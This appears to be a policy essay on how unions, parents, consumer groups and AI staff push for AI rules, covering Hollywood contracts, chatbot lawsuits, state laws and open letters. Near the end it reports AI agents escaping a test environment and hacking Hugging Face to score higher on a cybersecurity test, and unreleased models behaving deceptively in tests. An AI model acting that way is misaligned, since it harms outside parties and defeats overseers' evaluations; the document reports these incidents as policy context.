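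NHTSA began to issue more standards again around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. Many of these standards required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, so companies had little reason to sue, though consumer groups sometimes did. After faulty tires caused deadly rollovers, Congress ordered NHTSA in 2000 to require a device that warns drivers of low tire pressure. The agency allowed a cheap version that could miss the pressure loss if all four tires lost air together. Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and a New York group sued, and in 2003 a federal appeals court threw out the rule as too weak.

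## Unions and AI: Hollywood contracts and the split over data centers

Nader's groups could get safety rules only through Congress, an agency or a judge, but a union can also negotiate them into its contract with employers. In 2023, two Hollywood unions went on strike and won some of the first binding limits on how companies use AI. But American unions have not led a general campaign for AI safety policy. Most have no contract with the companies that build AI, and some have members who earn a good living from its growth.

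### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. AI was not among its priorities when it began preparing for contract talks in late 2022, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*. Then ChatGPT came out, and within a few months many writers feared that studios would replace them with AI. The guild proposed limits on AI, but the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services, rejected them and offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead. Several studio executives later admitted that this was a mistake because it made writers suspect the worst.

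The writers' strike began on May 2, 2023, and lasted 148 days. In July the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days. Writers and actors had not been on strike at the same time since 1960.

The writers' contract lets studios use AI but removes much of the financial reason to replace writers with it. The minimum fee for rewriting a screenplay is just over a quarter of the fee for an original. If an original paid $100,000, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a poor first draft, then hired a writer to fix it for about $26,000. Under the 2023 terms, the person who fixes the draft counts as its first writer and gets the full $100,000. Studios also have to disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer, and they can't require writers to use AI, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

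The actors were more worried about digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Under their contract, a producer usually has to give 48 hours' notice before scanning an actor. It also has to describe how it will use the replica and get the actor's separate signature. Producers can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring them. But SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* concedes that a producer can refuse to hire anyone who won't agree to a scan. This probably means that a star can refuse and keep the part but an extra can't.

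### What the contracts left open

Neither union stopped studios from using members' work to train AI models. The WGA reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal, and SAG-AFTRA said it kept the same right without putting it in the contract. Both were waiting for the courts to decide.

Federal labor law made it harder for the unions to get more. Employers have to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but they can refuse to discuss other matters. Brookings thought the studios were within their rights when they refused for months to bargain over AI. SAG-AFTRA thought that employers had to bargain over some uses of AI but not others, and that nobody yet knew where the line was.

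The unions also had no contract with the AI developers, and a deal with a studio such as Disney does not bind a developer such as OpenAI. Even if the WGA had won everything it asked for, the companies that train the most capable models could still have decided for themselves how to test them and when to release them.

Some of the contract terms spread into state law. In September 2024 California passed Assembly Bill 2602, which SAG-AFTRA had backed. It voids a contract clause allowing an employer to replace a performer's work with a digital replica if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them and the clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The actors' 2023 contract uses the same phrase. A companion law requires consent from a dead performer's estate, and New York passed its own version of the contract law the same year. Non-union performers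 therefore got some of what the strikers had won. Anne Lofaso, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), said that contract gains tend to create political pressure to extend them to other workers.

### Why Hollywood could bargain

Hollywood has few large employers, and the AMPTP bargains for them together. One agreement covers most of the industry, so a studio that accepts limits on AI needn't worry that its main rivals will save money by ignoring them. Most American unions bargain with one company or workplace at a time. The closest parallel in Bloomberg Government's reporting is the casino industry, where the Culinary Workers Union represents a large share of the workforce and has won advance notice of new technology.

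The members were also hard to replace. Studios could not make shows without writers in 2023, and the actors' strike stopped much of the remaining production. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created the series *BoJack Horseman*, thought the writers had to act while "the machines aren't good enough to completely replace us." If he was right, this part of their leverage shrinks as the models improve.

The public knew the strikers' work and mostly took their side. In an August 2023 Gallup poll, 72 percent of Americans supported the writers and 19 percent the studios. An anonymous studio executive had told a reporter that the plan was to wait until union members started losing their homes. The remark helped the strikers by giving the public someone to blame, as GM's use of detectives had done for the car safety campaign in 1966.

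The studios also had their own reason to keep human writers. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that only human work can be copyrighted, so a studio that let AI write a whole script might not own the result. This made the writers' demands easier to accept. Banks and call centers don't face this risk when they replace staff with AI.

Few other workers have these advantages. Unions represented about 6 percent of private-sector workers in 2023, and a smaller share in the industries most exposed to AI.

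### The 2026 negotiations

Both unions negotiated new contracts in 2026 without striking. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers reached a deal within weeks, and 90 percent of those who voted approved it. The writers' contract keeps all the AI terms from 2023 and adds a requirement that studios notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss payment for writers, but the contract does not guarantee any.

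The writers' biggest gain was in health insurance. The WGA expects the contract to add at least $321 million in contributions to its health fund, which had run into trouble as medical costs rose and the industry cut jobs. A union can only insist on so much in one negotiation, and the WGA seems to have used most of its bargaining power to keep its members insured.

The actors had planned to ask for a payment nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A producer who used a synthetic performer, a character made entirely by AI, would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider the proposal because they were not yet using synthetic performers.

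The studios agreed instead not to put a synthetic performer in a role a union member could play unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production. The producer has to notify the union and bargain with it. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, possibly more than a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects a dispute to take about a month, and he thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers.

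He may be right, but the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so much will depend on how the first few arbitrators interpret it. A flat fee would have been easier to enforce, but it would have let a rich studio replace actors whenever it was willing to pay.

Another new term may matter more in the long run because it protects the union's ability to strike, on which its other gains depend. The contract now forbids producers to replace striking performers with their replicas, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. In 2023 a producer could still use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had consented to that use beforehand.

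The actors ratified the deal about a month after their leaders made it, with 91 percent in favor, though fewer than one in five members voted. The Associated Press (2026) noted that both contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

One advantage of contracts over statutes is that both sides have to revisit them when they expire. But each renewal tests the union's leverage again, and AI can change a lot during a four-year contract like the writers', which runs until May 2030.

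### What the AFL-CIO asks for

On October 15, 2025, the AFL-CIO, whose unions have nearly 15 million members, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight priorities. In April 2026 the federation joined a group of 40 organizations that asked Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) gives the text of the request.

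The table sorts their main demands by the kind of harm they would address.

| Aim | AFL-CIO program, October 2025 | Letter to Congress, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting jobs and pay | Bargaining over new technology; notice of job cuts; income support and retraining; consent and payment for creative work used in training | A federal minimum of protection for workers' rights and livelihoods |
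| Limiting surveillance and automated decisions | Consent before employers collect data; human review of decisions on hiring, pay and firing; no use of AI to detect union organizing | Action on workplace surveillance, discrimination and privacy |
| Preventing catastrophic harm | No specific demand; the closest are testing, whistleblower protection and liability for systems that harm workers or the public | No specific demand |

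Some priorities fit none of these categories, such as rules on government purchases of AI and penalties for using deepfakes to undermine elections. The letter's signers also opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The bottom row is not quite empty. Strong whistleblower protection and heavy liability for AI companies, both of which the AFL-CIO wants, could make a catastrophe less likely. Its demand for testing before and during use could also cover dangerous models, but the federation lists it under harmful uses of AI in the workplace and seems to have meant scheduling and monitoring software. The AFL-CIO did not ask for limits on releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

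Olson's theory predicts this. The miners of 1969 wanted a dust limit because they breathed the dust. An engineered pandemic would kill electricians and bankers alike, so union members have no more reason than anyone else to pay to prevent one. They have a much stronger reason to pay to protect their jobs.

But unions can change their priorities. The AFL-CIO also ranked workplace safety low in the 1960s, until a few union employees and an insecure Steelworkers president pushed for it. It can also draw on public trust. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports the federation's finding that workers trust unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them, though the AFL-CIO has an obvious interest in that result.

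The unions may also have found allies. The signers of the April letter include Public Citizen, which Nader founded, and Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety laws. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, added its name in May. A similar mix of unions and outside groups helped pass the workplace safety law in 1970, and the outside groups mattered most in the final votes. Although outside groups have now joined the unions' campaign for worker protection, the unions have not yet made catastrophic risk a cause of their own.

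Unions mostly want more bargaining power. In a brief on November 30, 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute urged Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need. That is a good argument for rules about scheduling software or layoffs, but a weaker one for rules about frontier models, because nurses and bookkeepers have no special knowledge of how to test them.

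### The split over data centers

No construction union signed the April letter in its own name, although several belong to the AFL-CIO. The building trades build the huge data centers that AI companies need.

The data center jobs came at a good time for construction workers, because other private nonresidential construction fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July and came to more than $133 billion over two years. A local branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia took on hundreds of new apprentices.

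In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan that OpenAI is developing with the software company Oracle. In return, the unions have helped the industry politically. Fortune (2026) reported that they answer complaints about data centers' power use, water use and noise more bluntly than technology executives do, and often side with pro-business Republicans against progressive Democrats.

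The teachers have a different reason to cooperate. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with support from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to halt data center construction nationwide, but said the union did not support the halt. The AFT also signed the April letter. The union may find it harder to confront the companies while they help pay for its training program, though it would be unfair to call it their captive.

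Other unions object to the construction itself. In August 2026 an official of the electricians' union branch in Northern Virginia wrote in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centers if it wanted to keep using the internet. Tyler Turner, president of an office workers' union, replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. The public employees' union AFSCME passed a resolution that month about data centers' heavy water use, according to its *Data Centers* (2026).

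Within a union federation, the members with a definite and immediate stake usually care more about winning the argument over data centers. An electrician on a data center site gets a paycheck this week and knows where it comes from, while an office worker may or may not lose a job to AI in a few years and couldn't trace the loss to any particular building.

The AFL-CIO has mostly avoided the dispute. At its convention in June 2026, leaders criticized politicians for doing too little about AI but opposed a halt to data center construction, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, complained that an order by California's governor offered more research when workers needed action, but she thought companies could build data centers responsibly. The convention's main resolution on jobs included AI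 in an industrial strategy, alongside manufacturing and infrastructure, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *Summary Resolutions Passed 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

The building trades may have more leverage over frontier AI developers than any other American unions, because the companies are in a hurry and can't quickly replace thousands of electricians. In theory, the unions could refuse to work on a data center until the developer agreed to outside testing of its models. Labor law might not allow such a strike, and the unions have instead used their leverage to get work and apprenticeships, which give them more reason than other unions to help the companies.

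### Voters turn against data centers

Local residents have been much more hostile to data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Mills Rodrigo saw the results as a sign of political momentum.

People who live near a planned data center are well placed to organize because they are few, can identify each other, and expect to be harmed themselves. Opponents mostly talk about electricity bills, water use and noise.

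Mills Rodrigo thought unions were missing a chance to turn this anger into a broader campaign against the expansion of AI. Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, so the chance is real. But it isn't clear that such a campaign would do much for AI safety. A town that rejects a data center avoids the noise and perhaps higher bills, but the company can look for another town and keep running its existing models without testing them any differently. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI progress might slow. That would leave more time to win safety rules, which would still be needed.

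The votes give opponents leverage, because delays cost AI companies money. A local government can use this leverage to ask for quieter fans or a new water main. But it lacks the expertise, and usually the legal authority, to negotiate over how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

### Australian unions and the planned regulator

Australian unions have asked for something closer to AI safety policy. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his government's planned AI legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the country's main union federation, welcomed the plan the same day in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The federation had called for legal protections since 2024. It also argued that companies should not train frontier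 models in Australia until those protections were in place, and that the regulator should be able to impose large penalties.

Jobs were still a large part of the argument. The federation pointed out that the airline Qantas had announced 850 job cuts that day as it sped up its use of AI, and listed cuts at two banks and a software company. It also cited a recent breach at Medicare, the public health insurer, as evidence that AI companies can't regulate themselves. But unlike the AFL-CIO, it used these complaints together to call for one regulator with power over the developers.

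Political access probably explains the difference better than union membership does. About 13 percent of Australian employees belong to a union, only a little more than in the United States. Unions founded the Australian Labor Party in the 1890s, and many still belong to the party, which is now in government. American unions support Democrats but have no formal place in the party, and in 2026 they faced a Republican president who wanted fewer rules on AI.

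We should not give the unions too much credit, since the press release is their own account and a prime minister can have many reasons to announce a regulator. In November 2026, the regulator was only a plan. Australia may have some leverage over companies that want to train models there, but the companies can go elsewhere if the rules are too strict.

### How 33 parliaments talk about AI and work

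Unions need legislators to pass laws, and most legislators who discuss AI and work want more of the technology. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches in many languages for words related to AI and automation, which left 19,411. They then used a language model, which was not given the speaker's party, to identify the speeches about work. There were 5,317, or about one in 285 of all the speeches collected.

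The model also recorded what each speaker wanted to do about AI. Human coders checked samples of its work. In the main sample of 538 speeches, the model and the lead coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant 98 percent of the time. On 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, the model and a second coder agreed 86 percent of the time.

| Response to AI | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
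|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, bans |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

The table gives shares of the responses that speakers mentioned in the 5,317 speeches, and one speech could contain two responses. It would leave out a legislator who spoke only about biological weapons, so the low figure for regulation is weak evidence about support for rules against catastrophe. It does suggest that unions asking for limits on AI at work have fewer supporters in parliament than companies asking for help adopting it.

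Radical-left parties favored restriction most consistently. About nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work described AI as a threat. Greens were split evenly between regulating AI and enabling it. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly saw an opportunity, and so did the radical right. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for such parties.

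Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions in most of these countries, described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, but on balance they favored adopting it. They may face a similar problem to the AFL-CIO, because their voters include workers who expect to gain from AI and others who expect to lose.

Chueri and Törnberg found that the largest group of calls for regulation, 36 percent, concerned copyright, the media and creative workers. Only 13 percent concerned management by algorithm, human oversight and similar protections at work, although these affect far more people. Writers and actors seem to have been unusually successful at getting politicians' attention, as they were at getting the public's in 2023.

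Governing parties were also somewhat more favorable to adoption than opposition parties, after controlling for ideology, country and year. A social democratic party in government would therefore be unlikely to propose strict rules, which makes the Australian plan more surprising.

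## Parents and consumers: the campaign over chatbots

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have led the closest equivalent to Nader's campaign. They have blamed a particular product and given legislators a story that voters understand. Unlike Nader, they can also sue as victims. Within two years of the first prominent lawsuit, California and New York had passed strict laws on children's use of chatbots, and nine states had sued OpenAI. These laws mostly concern children, and it is less clear how much they help with AI's most severe risks.

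### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed that first suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. She also sued Google and the app's two founders. The founders had just rejoined Google in a deal that brought the startup $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

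The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product with a defective design, which mattered because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. But the case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

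In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the company's terms of use.

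Many more families have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that worked on both of these cases, filed four new suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones. A single proceeding in California now coordinates many of the suits. One plaintiff, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died, can sue in California even though he can't vote there. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on December 1, 2026, that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

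Proving that a chatbot caused a death will be hard. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. Many were surely in danger before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The families have unusually detailed evidence, because the conversations are on record. But nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, whereas the car safety campaign could draw on years of crash research.

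Winning a lawsuit may also bring little money. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in late 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." The lawsuits may have contributed, though the company also had trouble earning revenue. Bankruptcy normally halts suits against a company and leaves the people it harmed to compete with its other creditors. The victims of steamboat explosions had a similar problem after 1838.

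### What California and New York passed

In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. The next month, senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. A year later Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

The states acted faster. In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, a bill by State Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors when they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119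 (Padilla)* (2026). Families can sue companies that don't comply, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might amount to a complete ban for minors. The bill's requirement that companies rule out such harms first is closer to what many people want for frontier models than SB 243, which mostly sets out what a company must do when a conversation becomes dangerous.

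After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the bill, proposed rival ballot initiatives, then merged them in January 2026. Going to the ballot probably gave the advocates leverage, because a company can lobby to amend a bill but has to accept or fight an initiative as written. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed Padilla's next bill unless legislators amended it, though it called the bill an important step in the right direction and said the subject belonged in the legislature, not on the ballot.

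That bill, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, at an event where Maria Raine held a photograph of her son, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It also revives parts of the vetoed bill. Companies must undergo independent audits and send the findings to the state attorney general, who will also oversee a system for reporting incidents.

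Families' right to sue seems to have narrowed as the bill changed. In the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* described a bill that would let children sue if violations harmed them. According to a summary from Padilla's office, the final version allows suits over violations involving crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful outputs. Families probably can't sue a company just for skipping its audit, so the attorney general would have to enforce that requirement.

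OpenAI supported the law. It had already introduced parental controls in September 2025, so complying may cost it less than it costs smaller rivals, which would make it one of Yandle's bootleggers. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, or have thought the rules were sensible.

The New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, went further in some respects. It prohibits 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including flattery, encouragement to keep secrets, and claims to be a real person with feelings. Companies must also check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek damages or have a court shut the chatbot down. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. Telling a child that her essay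 is good could be flattery or ordinary encouragement, and companies have only until January 1, 2027, to work out the difference.

### State lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Padilla's law applies only in California, but every state has a general consumer protection law that its attorney general can use without new legislation. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it mainly of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. Eight of these nine states have Republican attorneys general, so child safety has support well beyond the Democratic states that usually pass the strictest technology laws.

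The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text, and Bernard and Hendrix noticed that the suits closely follow earlier claims against Meta. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta had agreed in August to major changes in how minors use Instagram and Facebook. That settlement gave the states a method and a reason to think it would work again.

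The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On the day the eight states sued, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use before bringing a case. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic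 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The words "likely to cause" let the agency act before anyone has been hurt.

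Still, this power doesn't fit the incidents very well. Several involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and no consumer had bought those models. The FTC might argue instead that the companies misled customers about how careful they were. That could make voluntary safety promises binding, but it could also lead companies to promise less.

Parents do not seem to have started this inquiry. The security incidents did more to prompt it, and the Trump administration wanted to look firm with AI companies. But the families had helped make chatbots a consumer protection issue, and the FTC had already ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

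### Who does the work and who pays

There are too many American parents for most of them to help pay for a campaign, as Olson would predict. The families who sue have a private reason to act, because they may win damages and learn what happened. Their suits also alert everyone else to the danger. But a family's interests can conflict with the public's when a company offers to settle. A settlement can spare the family years of litigation, but other parents lose the evidence that a trial would have made public.

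| Part of the campaign | Main resources | Do they depend on mass income or membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved families | Testimony, public sympathy, the right to sue | No |
| Trial lawyers | Expertise, paid for by a share of what they win | No, but they need defendants who can pay |
| Children's advocates, such as Common Sense Media | Staff and publicity, paid for largely by foundations, large donors and business partnerships | Mostly not |
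| Parents' groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction | Volunteers in local chapters, donations | Yes |
| Consumer groups | Staff and policy expertise, paid for by dues, grants and subscriptions | Partly |
| State attorneys general | Public lawyers and legal powers | Yes, through taxes and votes |

The Consumer Federation of America shows why the answer for consumer groups is only "partly". Its members are other nonprofits, some funded by small donations or subscriptions and others by grants. In 2025 it led a coalition that asked the FTC to investigate chatbots posing as therapists.

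Like the consumer movement in 1966, the campaign has won a lot without a mass membership. It depends instead on foundations, which can change their priorities, and on trial lawyers, who will lose interest if the families keep losing. The children's groups also have business ties that could make them more cautious. Common Sense Media had a partnership with OpenAI before the two sponsored an initiative together, although the group still supported New York's law and called it the strongest of its kind in the country.

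### Does this help with severe AI risks?

Garcia and the Raines could identify the victim, the product and the company. Nobody can yet do that for an engineered pandemic, so no victim can testify or sue. If a legislator prevents one, the parents whose children would have died won't know to be grateful.

Lawsuits also deter very large harms poorly. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. It would have too little reason to spend on prevention even if it were certain to lose every case.

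The chatbot laws themselves would do little about such risks. Companies may even find rules for children an attractive compromise, because those rules address the public's most vivid complaint without restricting frontier development.

The main reply is that child-safety campaigns create legal tools, expertise and political support that other safety rules can use. Adam's Law requires audits and incident reports, two of the main tools of AI safety policy, and the attorney general's office will need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. By mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A ruling that a chatbot is a product could help someone injured by an AI agent. Legislators such as Padilla have learned the subject and found that it is popular with voters,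 and parents have helped resist federal attempts to override state AI laws.

This reply is stronger for institutions than for expertise. Someone who can check whether a chatbot flirts with 13-year-olds may know nothing about virology. But the state lawsuits are good evidence that some of the work on child safety also applies to other AI risks. The suits focus on children, but they also allege that "rogue" agents commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

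Those claims were possible because something had already gone wrong on a small scale. Consumer law may therefore help with severe risks that cause minor incidents first, as hacking by AI agents has. It protects much less against a danger whose first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

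## AI company staff: experts without a licensing body

Parents can describe what a chatbot told their children, but hardly anyone outside the industry can tell whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Most of the experts who could find out work for the companies that train the models. Many boiler engineers also worked for companies with a stake in the rules, but through their professional society they still produced a code that nearly every state wrote into law. AI researchers have no comparable organization, so when they disagree with an employer about safety, they mostly rely on open letters and threats to resign.

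### What gives a profession leverage

An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous can refuse to approve it, but the manager may ask somebody else. Licensing makes a willing replacement harder to find. American states generally require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for a bridge or a public building. An engineer who seals a dangerous plan can lose the license, and with it the right to do such work for any employer, so the next engineer the manager asks has much the same reason to refuse.

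A technical code with legal force also helps, because an engineer can cite a rule that binds the employer instead of defending a personal judgment. Few people will refuse for long if doing so loses them their jobs, which a statute or a union contract can protect.

Few professions have all of this. ASME got its influence from the boiler code, not from licensing its members. Most states also exempt manufacturers' in-house product engineers, so the Corvair's designers probably didn't need a license.

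### Why software engineers have no license

As software took over more safety-critical work, some engineers wanted the people who wrote it to be licensed. Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) describes their argument that software errors could now cause unacceptable losses and the public needed protection. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the industry there took little notice.

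The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers. In May 1999 its council resolved that licensing was "premature and would not be effective" at making software more reliable. The next year the ACM left a joint effort to define the field's core knowledge because that work had become tied to licensing. It worried that a license would give the public false confidence.

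Other societies went ahead with a licensing exam for software engineers. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) describes how the National Society of Professional Engineers, two other engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board developed the exam, which was available from 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams, ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many good software engineers had the wrong background for it. The bigger problem was probably that hardly any employers or laws required the license.

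The ACM had good reasons, and an exam written in 2013 would be little help in identifying who can judge a frontier model. But the field now has no institution that could set a standard for such experts.

Computing societies mostly offer guidance on AI. Under the ACM's 2018 code of ethics, members should report signs of danger and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But the ACM's harshest penalty is expulsion, and nobody needs to be a member to work at OpenAI. The IEEE, the main society of electrical engineers, publishes a voluntary standard for handling ethical concerns during design. The EU's AI Act is closer to the boiler code, because companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Those standards mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit, not the training of frontier models.

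### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI had recently promised to stop enforcing exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticized the company.

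The 2026 letter had about a hundred times as many signers. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the text of which appears in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter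 had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026).

The letter united people who work for rival companies, as a profession normally does. But it hardly challenged management. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and an employee risks little by signing a letter that their boss has signed. The signers also didn't threaten to do anything if the government refused.

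The companies responded favorably. OpenAI agreed that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help the government prepare, according to a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said much the same on a podcast. The government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures may improve oversight, but they don't give anyone a way to slow development.

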